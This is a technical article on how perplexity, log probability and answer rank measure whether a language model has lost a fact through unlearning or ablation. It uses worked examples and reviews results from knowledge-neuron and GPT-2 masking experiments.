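# Perplexity, log probability and answer rank as measures of whether a language model has lost a fact

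## How a model's hold on a fact is read from its next-token probabilities

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A model trained on enough text will complete "The capital of France is" correctly, and in that sense it holds a fact. Researchers sometimes want a model to lose a fact. To judge whether it has, they commonly take the probability the model gives the correct answer and report it as a log probability, a perplexity, or the answer's rank among all possible next tokens. All three numbers come from the same list of output probabilities. People usually want to know what the model still contains, and how far its output can show this is disputed.

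### From text to probabilities

The pieces are called tokens, and developers fix the full list of them, the vocabulary, before training. The University of Washington's lecture slides *Tokenization* (2026) describe byte-pair encoding, a standard way to build that list. The algorithm starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a body of text into a new unit, until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. Common words tend to end up as one token and rare names as several.

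At each step, the model outputs a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To produce text, a program picks one token from the distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The program can always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, which is called sampling. The model answers questions the same way. After a prompt that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, one would expect "Charles" to be very probable, and "Darwin" to be very probable once "Charles" has been added.

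The network does not compute probabilities directly. It first computes a raw score for each token in the vocabulary, which Calvin University's *Logits and Perplexity in Causal Language Models* calls by its usual name, a logit. A function called softmax then exponentiates every logit and divides by the total:

p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where z(t) is the logit of token t and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

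Since the probabilities must add up to one, a token can lose probability either because its own logit falls or because the logits of other tokens rise. The probability alone does not show which happened.

### From a fact to a gold token

Tests of factual knowledge usually start from a triplet of subject, relation and object. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) uses a sentence template written for each relation, which turns (Dante, born-in, Florence) into "Dante was born in" followed by a blank. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues, 2023) likewise turns (house, IsA, building) into "A house is a". The token that correctly completes the prompt, here "building", is called the gold token.

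Both groups kept to facts whose object is a single token. Petroni and colleagues explain that longer answers require extra decoding settings, which obscure the knowledge being tested. They also found that, for some relations, changing the template made the same information easier or harder to retrieve, so they regard their results as a lower bound on what a model knows. A poor score on one wording is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a fact, even if no one has tried to remove it. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, also point out that "Tom likes to eat" can continue with "apples", "hamburgers" or "at midnight", so a low probability for any one of these may mean only that the prompt was vague.

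### The three scores on one small example

The log probability of the gold token is the natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats. It is zero when the model gives the gold token a probability of 1, and it becomes more negative as the probability falls. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability. For a single token, it equals one divided by the token's probability. Rank is the gold token's position when all tokens are ordered from most to least probable, so the most probable token has rank 1.

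Suppose a model with a five-token vocabulary is given the prompt "A house is a", and a removal (any change intended to make the model lose the fact) lowers the logit of "building" without changing the other four.

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Rank before | Logit after | Probability after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| building (gold) | 3.31 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.11 | 0.10 | 4 |
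| vehicle | 2.61 | 0.25 | 2 | 2.61 | 0.45 | 1 |
| tool | 2.10 | 0.15 | 3 | 2.10 | 0.27 | 2 |
| plant | 1.34 | 0.07 | 4 | 1.34 | 0.13 | 3 |
| fruit | 0.49 | 0.03 | 5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 5 |

The log probability of "building" falls from ln 0.50 = −0.69 to ln 0.10 = −2.30, a drop of 1.61 nats. Its perplexity rises from 1/0.50 = 2 to 1/0.10 = 10, so the perplexity difference (the value after removal minus the value before) is 8. Its rank goes from 1 to 4, a rank change of 3. Its logit falls by 2.20, more than the log probability does, because the total in the softmax denominator also shrinks. The smaller total raises the probabilities of the four wrong tokens, even though their logits do not change.

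A model's probability for an answer of several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses both this product and a length-normalised version, which is the n-th root of the product for an answer of n tokens. Perplexity is one divided by that root. If a model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.02 and then "Darwin" 0.50, the product is 0.01, the square root is 0.10, and the perplexity of the answer is 10. Rank orders single tokens, so it does not extend as naturally to whole answers unless someone first lists rival answers.

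Real models spread their probability over tens of thousands of tokens. Petroni and colleagues print sample outputs from BERT-large, a model trained to fill in a blank from the words on both sides of it. For "Hamburg Airport is named after", the gold token "Hamburg" had a log probability of −7.5; for "A pond is for", the gold token "fish" had −2.8. Both tokens ranked fourth, but their perplexities are about 1,800 and 16 if the logarithms are natural. A larger vocabulary also makes a high rank harder to reach, so the group compared its models on a common list of about 21,000 tokens.

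### Why people remove facts, and how

*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) finds three motives for unlearning that recur across the literature. Privacy law, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, gives people a right to have their data deleted. Copyright holders may demand that a model stop reproducing their work. And some knowledge is hazardous, such as step-by-step instructions for making explosives or pathogens. Bayazit and colleagues had a scientific reason instead. If removing a small set of weights stops a model from expressing a fact, the model needed those weights to express it, which is a clue to where it stores what it knows.

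The direct solution would be to retrain the model from scratch without the unwanted data, but Qiu and colleagues call this impractical for large models. Researchers instead use three families of methods that need less computation. Unlearning is further training meant to make the model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Editing changes selected weights to replace the old answer with a chosen new one. Switching off weights means setting some to zero and leaving the rest unchanged, as Bayazit and colleagues did with several sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

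Ordinary training minimises the average negative log probability of the next token, according to course material from Calvin University, and that average is the logarithm of perplexity. Gradient ascent, a basic unlearning method, instead raises the average on the text that the model should lose. Because this optimises for high perplexity on that text, high perplexity alone shows little more than that the optimiser worked.

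### Why a target set needs a control set

The target set contains the facts the model is meant to lose. The control set contains facts or text on which the model's behavior should not change. A control set is needed because poor results on the target set alone don't show that specific facts were removed. A model with scrambled weights would also do badly on every target fact.

Bayazit and colleagues trained a mask to switch off selected weights of GPT-2 small. The training objective had separate terms for suppressing the target facts, protecting other facts, and protecting ordinary text. With all three terms, perplexity rose by 378 on the target facts and by 1.6 on the control facts, averaged over three target sets and two random seeds. Without the term that protects other facts, it rose by about 21,000 on the target facts and about 1,700 on the control facts. The model had lost its hold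 on facts of this form in general, though the target figure on its own would look like a far more thorough removal of the target facts.

Perplexity on ordinary text rose by only 0.2 in that damaged model, so a control set of running prose would not have revealed the damage. This supports using the two kinds of control that Qiu and colleagues describe: material close to the target but distinct from it, and general knowledge far from it. For a model meant to forget the Harry Potter books, the close material might be mythology or details of how the films were made.

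A control set shows whether the damage was limited to the target facts, but not how high the perplexity on those facts should be. The natural comparison for that is a model trained in the same way but without the target facts.

### Why researchers use these scores

Perplexity, log probability and answer rank take little compute, which is the obvious reason to use them. For a single-token answer, one run of the model on the prompt yields all three. To get a fuller picture, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and had another language model judge which were correct. They list the computation this required as a limitation. The three scores also need no grader. Human and machine graders can weigh a whole answer, including its wording, but Qiu and colleagues note that such graders are black boxes with their own biases.

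These measures can also detect changes that a test of the generated answer misses. Suppose a weaker removal had lowered the probability of "building" in the invented example only from 0.50 to 0.40. Greedy decoding would still produce "building", so a test based only on the generated answer would record no effect. The log probability, however, would have dropped by 0.22 nats, and the perplexity would have risen from 2 to 2.5. Rank would not have changed, since it moves in whole steps, but it can show changes further down the list. For example, a gold token can fall from rank 5 to rank 500 while the generated answer is wrong throughout.

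There is also evidence that tokens ranked below the first choice carry information. On the largest collection of facts that Petroni and colleagues tested, BERT-large ranked the gold token first in about 32% of cases, in the top ten in around 60%, and in the top hundred in 80%. They also found that the model's first choice was right more often when its log probability was higher. This supports reading probability as a sign of knowledge, but it is a correlation across facts in an intact model. A removal procedure can lower the probability of one answer alone, and the correlation may not hold afterwards.

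### Three claims that a worse score might support

When the gold token's score gets worse, one may conclude that the model no longer outputs the fact, that it no longer gives the fact a higher probability than the alternatives, or that its weights no longer store the fact. Reports of successful removal do not always specify which.

Whether a fact still appears in a model's generated text depends on the decoding method. In the invented example, greedy decoding never produces "building" after the removal, but sampling still produces it one time in ten.

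Preference concerns the order of the answers. Gekhman and colleagues measure it by pairing each correct answer with each plausible wrong one and taking the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. For "building" against the four wrong answers, the fraction is 4/4 before the removal and 1/4 after. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) instead uses a cutoff in the ranking, so that a model knows a fact "at 3" if the gold token is among its top three. By this measure, the invented model has lost the fact at 3 but still knows it at 4.

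A model can stop stating a fact but still rank the correct answer above every wrong one. If it learns to reply that it is unsure, the refusal ranks first and the gold token may rank second. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports this pattern in models that had not undergone unlearning. When they answered "unsure", the tokens ranked just below the top often contained the correct answer.

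The claim that the weights no longer hold the fact is by far the strongest, and a low output probability does not establish it. The answer may instead be suppressed, meaning that it becomes improbable at the output while the information may remain inside the model. Gekhman and colleagues give an example of this gap between output and internal information, again in a model from which nothing had been removed. They asked Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and the correct "Volvo Buses" a probability close to zero. They then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activations and estimates whether a proposed answer is right. The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones. A probe is also trained, and the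 model cannot always use the information that a probe can read. However, the group trained this probe on other questions, so it is unlikely to have learned the answer from its own training.

Which claim matters depends on why the fact had to be removed. A publisher who objects to a chatbot reciting a novel may be content if the chatbot no longer recites it. A developer who plans to release the weights of a model with hazardous knowledge needs much more, because anyone who downloads the weights can train them further. According to *SoK* (2025), some methods aim to remove the model's internal knowledge and others only to control its behaviour. Both kinds can raise the perplexity of the same gold token by the same amount.

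## What the formulas for perplexity, log probability and rank reward and miss

Perplexity, log probability and rank often disagree on which of two removals did more, and much of the disagreement follows from the formulas alone.

### Why the starting perplexity matters

Let P be the perplexity of a gold token before the removal, and suppose its log probability then falls by d nats. The log probability goes from −ln P to −ln P − d, so the new perplexity is exp(ln P + d) = P·e^d, and

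perplexity difference = P·e^d − P = P(e^d − 1).

The factor e^d − 1 depends only on what fraction of its probability the token lost, while P measures how unsure the model was before the removal. If a removal halves the token's probability, then d = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so e^d − 1 equals 1 and the perplexity difference equals P.

The same formula holds for a set of facts if P is the exponential of their average loss. On GPT-2 small, the target sets of Bayazit and colleagues had starting perplexities from 51.9, for facts around the word "building", to 517.8, for facts around "swimming". Halving every gold token's probability doubles perplexity, so it would add 52 on the building set and 518 on the swimming set. In the removals they ran, perplexity rose by 62 on the building set and 277 on the swimming set, but these were rises of 120% and 53%. They also noted that switching off random weights seemed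 to affect sets with a low starting perplexity less. The formula would produce that pattern even if the random damage raised every set's average loss by the same number of nats.

Dividing the increase in perplexity by the original perplexity P leaves e^d − 1, which allows a fairer comparison between sets. Bayazit and colleagues also report this relative increase, with averages between 253% and 5,589% for different sizes of GPT-2. If every fact had changed equally, those averages would correspond to drops in log probability of about 1.3 and 4.0 nats.

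All three scores barely change while the model is almost certain of the answer, so a well-known fact can lose much of its lead over the alternatives before the scores move noticeably. If m is the gold token's logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other logits, the token has a probability of 1/(1 + e^−m) and a perplexity of 1 + e^−m. When m falls from 10 to 5, perplexity rises from 1.00005 to 1.007, the log probability drops by less than 0.01 nats, and the rank stays at 1. When m falls from 0 to −5, the log probability drops by 4.3 nats. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) give this insensitivity at high certainty as their reason for training on a gap between logits rather than on a probability.

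### Four invented removals

In the first case, the gold token's probability for a well-learned fact falls from 0.90 to 0.40. Every rival token stays below 0.40, so greedy decoding still produces the answer.

In the second case, the model had barely learned the fact. The gold token's probability falls from 0.001 to 0.0005, and its rank falls from 300 to 450. A user would hardly ever have seen this answer before or after the change.

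In the third case, the model learns to refuse. The probability of a refusal token rises from almost zero to 0.99, and the probability of every other token falls to a hundredth of its previous value. The gold token's probability therefore falls from 0.80 to 0.008.

The fourth removal halves every logit, which flattens the distribution without changing its order. For simplicity, suppose the vocabulary has 50,400 tokens, the gold token has probability 0.50, and the others share the remainder equally. Halving the logits replaces each probability with its square root and then rescales the total to one. The gold token's probability falls to 0.0044 because there are so many other tokens, but the gold token still ranks first.

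| Case | Probability | Log probability lost (nats) | Perplexity difference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Less certain | 0.90 → 0.40 | 0.81 | 1.4 | 1 → 1 |
| 2. Barely known | 0.001 → 0.0005 | 0.69 | 1,000 | 300 → 450 |
| 3. Refusal | 0.80 → 0.008 | 4.61 | 124 | 1 → 2 |
| 4. Flattened | 0.50 → 0.0044 | 4.73 | 224 | 1 → 1 |

The second case is the largest of the four removals by perplexity difference and the smallest by log probability. Log probability seems closer to the truth here, but because it depends only on ratios, it still scores the loss in the second case almost as high as the loss in the first. In a thousand sampled answers, the first removal would reduce the number of correct answers by about 500, and the second by about 0.5.

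The last two cases lose nearly the same number of nats in opposite ways. Di Gennaro and colleagues observe that an answer's probability can fall because the model concentrates its probability on a few alternatives, spreads it broadly, or gets worse at predicting the next token in general. In the refusal case, the logits of "building" and the wrong answers are unchanged, so removing the refusal token and rescaling the remaining probabilities returns "building" to 0.80. The drop of 4.6 nats accurately describes the change in output, but it does not reliably show whether the model still prefers the right answer.

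Rank does better on that point, since it shows the gold token directly below the refusal. It is also more informative than log probability in the flattened case, because many programs sample only from the k most probable tokens. With k = 100, the gold token would regain about 69% of the probability, since the program discards the long tail that had absorbed it.

But rank has nothing to report about the first case, in which the chance of a correct sampled answer fell by more than half.

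### What one step in rank is worth

A token's perplexity limits how far down the ranking it can be. If a token has probability p and rank r, then r tokens have a probability of at least p. Their probabilities can't sum to more than one, so r is at most 1/p, which is the token's perplexity. A gold token with a perplexity of 10 must therefore be among the top ten. But a good rank doesn't guarantee a low perplexity, since the flattened case ends at rank 1 with a perplexity of 225.

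The change in logit needed to alter a token's rank varies widely. Suppose the gold token has a probability of 0.90 and its nearest rival 0.01. The gold token's logit can fall by 4.5, the natural logarithm of 90, before it loses first place. Far down the list, thousands of tokens may have probabilities within 10% of each other, and a fall of 0.1 in the logit could move a token below all of them. A drop from rank 1 to 2 changes what greedy decoding produces, but a drop from 20,000 to 25,000 may be noise.

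This matters when one number summarises the ranks of several facts. For example, five facts might have ranks 1, 1, 1, 2 and 5. Removal A moves the last fact to rank 20,000 and leaves the others unchanged. Removal B moves the five facts to ranks 20, 20, 30, 40 and 50.

| Summary | Before | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rank | 2 | 4,001 | 32 |
| Median rank | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| Exponential of mean log rank | 1.6 | 8.3 | 29.9 |
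| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.04 |

Judged by mean rank, removal A looks 125 times as thorough as B, even though the model still ranks the correct answer first for three of the five facts. The median understates the damage, because it stays at 1 after A and would do so even if a removal completely destroyed two of the five facts.

Mean reciprocal rank is the average of one divided by each answer's rank, so a higher value means that the model ranks the answers closer to the top. Qiu and colleagues list it among the measures that unlearning research has borrowed from information retrieval. It is most sensitive to changes near the top of the list. A fall from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers a fact's score by 0.5, whereas a fall from 100 to 20,000 lowers it by less than 0.01. This makes the measure useful for judging whether users will see the answer, but nearly useless for comparing two removals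 that both pushed the answer far down the list.

The logarithm of rank rises by the same amount when an answer drops from 1 to 2 as when it drops from 10,000 to 20,000, much as log probability falls by the same amount each time the probability halves. It is probably the best single summary for a removal experiment, because one lost fact can't dominate it and a group of lost facts still raises it noticeably. Ranks far down the list are noisy, and the logarithm reduces that noise without removing it.

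### The perplexity of a uniform output

A model with no preference among the V tokens in its vocabulary gives each one a probability of 1/V. The gold token then has a perplexity of V and a log probability of −ln V. This is −10.8 nats for GPT-J-6B, which has a vocabulary of 50,400 tokens (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024, *REVS*), and −11.8 nats for Llama-3-8B, which has 128,256. The same complete loss of preference gives a perplexity more than twice as high on Llama-3-8B, so raw perplexities from models with different vocabularies are not comparable.

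Bayazit and colleagues removed facts using a training objective that penalised the distance between the model's predictions on those facts and the uniform distribution. Perfect success would give every gold token a perplexity of V, the vocabulary size. How far a token's log probability can fall before reaching that uniform level depends on where it starts. On GPT-J-6B, a gold token with a starting probability of 0.50 can fall 10.1 nats, while one that starts at 0.001 can fall only 3.9.

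Ignorance alone should not push perplexity above V, the vocabulary size, but perplexity has no upper limit. In a vocabulary of 50,400, a gold token with a perplexity of a million is about twenty times less probable than chance. A model can hardly produce that by knowing nothing about the answer; something in it must single the token out to lower its probability. Gradient ascent can lead to this because, as Di Gennaro and colleagues point out, it has nothing built in to stop the probability from falling. They contrast it with negative preference optimisation, an unlearning method whose updates weaken once the text is much less likely than under the original model.

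When a model gives every token the same probability, the gold token's rank depends on how the program breaks ties. If it breaks them at random, the expected rank for GPT-J-6B is about 25,200, but a single fact could have any rank. One would not expect a uniform output from a model that was never trained on the fact, since such a model would still give nouns higher probability after "A house is a".

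### Answers of several tokens

For an answer a of n tokens to a question q, perplexity is one divided by the length-normalised probability, as the formula shows:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(i)) = (p(1) · p(2) · … · p(n))^(−1/n) = 1 / P(a|q)^(1/n),

where p(i) is the probability of the i-th token. The length-normalised probability is a standard score on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, write it as P(a|q)^(1/|a|), and *GROM* (2026) still reports it. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) carries the idea over to models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right, by turning their average loss per token back into a probability. The two scores carry the same information, but their differences don't match. A fall in length-normalised probability from 0.90 to 0.85 raises perplexity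 by 0.07; a fall from 0.10 to 0.05 raises it by 10.

Teacher forcing scores each token after the correct earlier ones, so a model can score well on the rest of an answer it is unlikely to start correctly. Suppose a removal lowers the probability of "Charles" from 0.80 to 0.001 as the first word of the answer to who wrote *The Origin of Species*, while "Darwin" keeps a probability of 0.98 after "Charles". The evaluator supplies the missing first name, and the model completes it. The first token has a perplexity of 1,000, but the two-token answer has a perplexity of 32, because perplexity averages log probability over the tokens. If the tokenizer had split the name into four tokens, with the last three at 0.98 each, the answer's perplexity would be 5.7, although the total log probability would barely change, from −6.93 to −6.97 nats.

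When the answer is a full sentence, the tokens that state the fact count for even less of the average. Qiu and colleagues reproduce a TOFU question about the name of a celebrated true crime author from Santiago, Chile. The reference answer opens with "The author in question is", gives the name Jaime Vasquez, and then mostly repeats the question. If an answer like this had 20 tokens and only one carried the fact, making that token a thousand times less probable would lower the average log probability by 6.9/20 = 0.35 nats and raise the answer's perplexity by only 41%, assuming the other tokens' probabilities stayed the same.

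The unnormalised product of the token probabilities avoids the dilution, but it measures the chance of reproducing the exact wording. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.50 each have a perplexity of 2 but a product below one in a million. Di Gennaro and colleagues prove a general bound under which, if ten of the twenty tokens each have a probability of at most 0.50, the whole answer has a probability of at most 0.50^10, about one in a thousand, whatever the other ten do. The bound applies only to verbatim copying, and the model may still state the fact in other words. Maini and colleagues similarly object that the perplexity of one reference answer gives an incomplete picture, because a correct answer has many phrasings. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that TOFU's own assessment of forgetting depends significantly on whether the evaluator scores the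 original answer or a paraphrase.

One remedy is to average over only the informative tokens, as *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) does. With a small Llama model and the largest of TOFU's target sets, a model trained on all the data gave those tokens an average probability of 0.957, and one retrained without the target facts gave them 0.415. The gap is wide, but 0.415 is high for facts the second model had never seen, presumably because many informative tokens are still easy to guess from the words before them.

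Ashuach and colleagues, who remove e-mail addresses, web addresses and social security numbers, extend rank to several tokens by considering only the two rarest tokens in each string. They score the string by whichever of the two the model ranks lower, reasoning that a leak requires the full sequence. This makes sense for an e-mail address, which is useless with one piece missing, but if the fact is who wrote a book, the surname alone reveals it. Bayazit and colleagues leave rank out for running text, where no token is especially important, because they consider its average over all tokens less informative.

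### Averages of perplexities and perplexities of averages

A single perplexity reported for a set of facts is an average, and it can be computed in two ways. One is to average the negative log probabilities and take the exponential, which gives the geometric mean of the individual perplexities. The other is to compute each fact's perplexity first and take the ordinary mean. The ordinary mean is never smaller than the geometric mean and can be far larger.

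Suppose two facts have perplexities of 2 and 2,000. The exponential of their mean negative log probability is 63, and the ordinary mean of their perplexities is 1,001. Halving the probability of the better-known fact doubles its perplexity to 4, which raises the exponential of the mean by 26 and the ordinary mean by 1. Halving the probability of the other fact instead also raises the exponential of the mean by 26, but it raises the ordinary mean by 1,000. The ordinary mean is therefore determined mainly by the facts that the model hardly knew. This is the effect of the factor P from the start of the section, here within a single average, and small sets are especially sensitive to it.

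Published figures can mix the two ways of averaging. For GPT-2 small, Bayazit and colleagues computed each target set's perplexity from its loss on the gold tokens, which suggests an exponential of a mean. But their combined figure for the seven WordNet sets, 162.4, is the ordinary mean of the seven perplexities. Averaging the logarithms throughout would have given about 142. The difference is modest because the seven perplexities are similar in size before any removal. They may not be similar afterwards, so the difference could be larger.

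A similar ambiguity affects the truth ratio, a TOFU score that divides the average length-normalised probability of several wrong answers by that of a paraphrased correct one. Maini and colleagues average the wrong answers with an arithmetic mean, but *Replay What Matters* (2026) and *GROM* use a geometric mean and keep the same name. Suppose the correct answer scores 0.10, one wrong answer scores 0.50 and four others score 0.02 each. The ratio is 1.16 with the arithmetic mean, so the wrong answers appear more probable than the correct one, but 0.38 with the geometric mean, so they appear less probable.

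### Whether ranks are steadier than probabilities

Qiu and colleagues write that raw probabilities vary extremely from token to token, a known limitation that can make a metric unstable. Citing *REVS*, they argue that ranks are a straightforward remedy because they give a more uniform distribution of scores. In *REVS*, Ashuach and colleagues also give a more practical reason for using ranks: a token that is no longer ranked first can still appear if someone samples repeatedly from the top k.

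The four invented cases only partly support the argument. After the removals, the gold tokens' probabilities run from 0.0005 to 0.40, a range of 800 to 1, and their ranks are 1, 450, 2 and 1. Three of these ranks look steady because rank discards information. In the refusal and flattened cases, the probability fell about a hundredfold. In the remaining case, where the model barely knew the fact, rank moved by 150 places for a loss of 0.69 nats. The log probabilities run only from −0.9 to −7.6, so taking logarithms already reduces the extreme values that Qiu and colleagues object to, while preserving the size of the change.

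The ranks of gold tokens are also unlikely to be uniform in practice. In the results of Petroni and colleagues, BERT-large ranked four fifths of them in its top hundred and the remaining fifth across some 21,000 lower places. A mean of such ranks would depend mostly on that fifth.

Ashuach and colleagues handle the tail by capping the score. They divide the rank by k and assign a score of 1 to any answer at rank k or below. With k = 100, the setting for their main results, the barely known fact scores 1 both before and after, so the noise disappears. The other three cases start at 0.01, and only the refusal changes, rising to 0.02. The cap therefore suits their purpose, which is to keep a secret string out of the model's likely outputs. As a measure of partial loss, the capped score would show almost no change in any of the four cases.

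Rank and log probability cannot replace each other. Rank is worth reporting, preferably alongside the log probability before and after, because it adds information about rival answers.

| Measure | What it captures well | What it misses or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability | Proportional loss, whatever the starting level | Which tokens gained; the absolute chance of seeing the answer; change in near-certain facts |
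| Perplexity difference | Small losses on facts that the model still outputs | Multiplies the loss by the starting perplexity; has no upper limit |
| Relative perplexity increase | Proportional loss, without the starting perplexity | Grows exponentially with the nats lost, so large losses dominate averages |
| Length-normalised probability | Answers of different lengths, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Easy later tokens and function words dilute the fact; depends on one wording |
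| Rank of the gold token | Whether rivals have overtaken the answer | The size of any lead or gap; unstable in the long tail |
| Mean rank | Facts that fall very far | A single fact can decide the result |
| Median rank | The typical fact, undisturbed by extremes | Complete loss of almost half the set |
| Mean log rank | Losses at the top and further down together | Some tail noise; probability lost without a change of order |
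| Mean reciprocal rank | Loss of first place | Nearly all movement below the top few |
| Capped rank | Whether the answer is still among the top k | Everything beyond k; partial loss at the top |

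## Experiments that remove facts and compare the scores

The scores also disagree in published removal experiments. Researchers in an early experiment reported changes in both perplexity and the gold token's probability. Later researchers questioned what a shift in output probability shows about stored knowledge.

### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied BERT-base, a smaller version of the BERT-large model that Petroni and colleagues tested. Each of its 12 layers has a feed-forward network with 3,072 intermediate values, called neurons. The group suspected that a few of these neurons control whether the model expresses a given fact. To find them, they raised one neuron at a time from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up how strongly the gold token's probability responded at each step. They kept the neurons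 that scored highly across many wordings of the same fact, which left about four per fact.

Setting those neurons to zero lowered the gold token's probability by 29% on average, a drop of about 0.34 nats in log probability. Zeroing a similar number of neurons chosen only because they were highly active lowered the probability by 1.5%.

They then tried to erase whole relations. They chose four that often involve personal information, found the 20 neurons that appeared most often among each relation's facts, and set those neurons' outgoing weights to zero. The table's figures for nats lost are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two perplexities.

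| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Increase | Nats lost | Perplexity on other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | 106.6% | 0.73 | 120.3 → 121.6 |
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | 36.7% | 0.31 | 143.6 → 149.5 |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | 128.2% | 0.83 | 120.1 → 125.3 |
| Work location | 58.0 | 140.0 | 141.2% | 0.88 | 138.0 → 151.9 |

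The erasure clearly affected the chosen relations more than the others, but it is less clear how much it removed. By perplexity difference, occupation lost about 36 times as much as work location (2,923 versus 82), but by log probability, occupation lost slightly less.

The starting perplexities also leave open whether BERT-base knew these facts. A model that guessed evenly among 500 common occupations would have a perplexity of 500 on people with those occupations. BERT-base started at 2,279, so on average it either did not know the occupations or did not treat the prompt as a request for one. In a separate experiment on changing facts, Dai and colleagues sampled only facts the model had learned. They describe no such filter for the erasures and report no random-neuron baseline for them.

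### When the probability moves but the answer stays

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu, Liu and colleagues repeated the neuron search on grammar, where each test has one right and one wrong form, such as "those" and "that" in "Carl cures those horses". They found a neuron in BERT-base whose removal made plural words such as "these", "those" and "several" significantly less probable before plural nouns. But the model still usually preferred the correct form. Before suppression, it chose correctly in 97.1% to 100% of cases across four sets of sentences, and suppressing the neurons lowered those figures by only 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points.

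This evidence is about grammar and applies to facts only by analogy. Niu and colleagues quote an earlier evaluation of factual edits, in which editing knowledge neurons made the model output a chosen new answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. That test is stricter than a test of removal needs to be, because an edit can fail it even if the old answer has disappeared. Dai and colleagues' experiment on changing facts is closer to a test of removal. They subtracted the old answer's representation from the neurons' output weights and added eight times the new answer's. After the edit, the old answer was no longer the model's first choice for 48.5% of the facts.

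The gold token can lose much of its probability and still rank first. Suppose it starts at 0.50 and loses 29% of that, the average in the suppression experiment, which leaves it at 0.355. If the other tokens share the gain in proportion to their original probabilities, only a token that started above 0.275 can overtake it, and most well-known facts have no other token that high.

Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons hold patterns of word use, which they do not consider knowledge. They conclude this partly because suppressing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less probable, a word that often accompanies plural nouns but does not require them. Whether such patterns count as knowledge depends partly on how one defines knowledge. Both sets of experiments support their narrower point that a significant fall in probability often leaves the answer unchanged.

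### A removal scored in three ways

Bayazit and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) report perplexity, rank and log probability for the same removals, an unusually full record. They used four versions of GPT-2, with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. These models date from 2019, so the experiments are better evidence about how the scores behave than about removal in current models.

The group gave each weight in the upper half of the model's layers an on-off switch and left the weight itself unchanged. Training adjusted only the switches. For the target facts, it minimised a loss that measures how far the model's output p is from a uniform distribution U over the V tokens of the vocabulary:

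KL(U ‖ p) = −ln V − (1/V) Σ ln p(t), where the sum runs over every token t.

This loss treats the gold token like any other token. Its slope with respect to the logit of token t is p(t) − 1/V, so it favours lowering the logit of any token more probable than 1/V and raising the logit of any token less probable. If the gold token starts above 1/V, which is chance level, the loss pushes its probability down towards that level but not below it. Two other terms kept the output close to the original model's on control facts and on Wikipedia text, and a last term kept the number of switched-off weights small.

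The target facts came from two databases. WordNet supplied seven sets of statements about categories, such as "A chart is a map", and ConceptNet supplied three sets of everyday knowledge, such as "A fruit can be eaten". Each set has between 11 and 40 facts. The group measured the control scores on facts it had kept out of training, and the target scores on the same facts and wordings it had used to train the switches, as expected when the aim is to remove those particular facts.

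The group also tried a coarser method that switches off whole neurons, meaning all the weights connected to the same input value. As a baseline, they switched off randomly chosen weights or neurons, in the same proportion as the learned mask in each part of the network. The averages for GPT-2 small over three random seeds were as follows.

| Facts | Switched off | Target: perplexity difference | Target: rank change | Control facts: perplexity difference | Control facts: rank change | Text: perplexity difference |
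|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | Learned weights | 590.9 | 320.9 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| WordNet | Learned neurons | 715.9 | 288.7 | 22.2 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| WordNet | Random weights | 24.3 | 12.0 | 14.6 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| WordNet | Random neurons | 23.8 | 17.0 | 8.3 | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| ConceptNet | Learned weights | 636.4 | 636.1 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| ConceptNet | Learned neurons | 22,422.0 | 8,720.2 | 71.9 | 29.4 | 5.4 |
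| ConceptNet | Random weights | 21.0 | 11.4 | 14.6 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| ConceptNet | Random neurons | 110.7 | 35.9 | 70.4 | 28.5 | 11.2 |

The learned weight masks removed only about 1% of the weights they could have removed, but by all three scores they affected the target facts far more than random masks of the same size did. The log probability of the gold tokens fell by 1.1 nats on WordNet and 0.9 on ConceptNet, compared with 0.1 and roughly zero under the random masks. The learned masks barely lowered it for the control facts.

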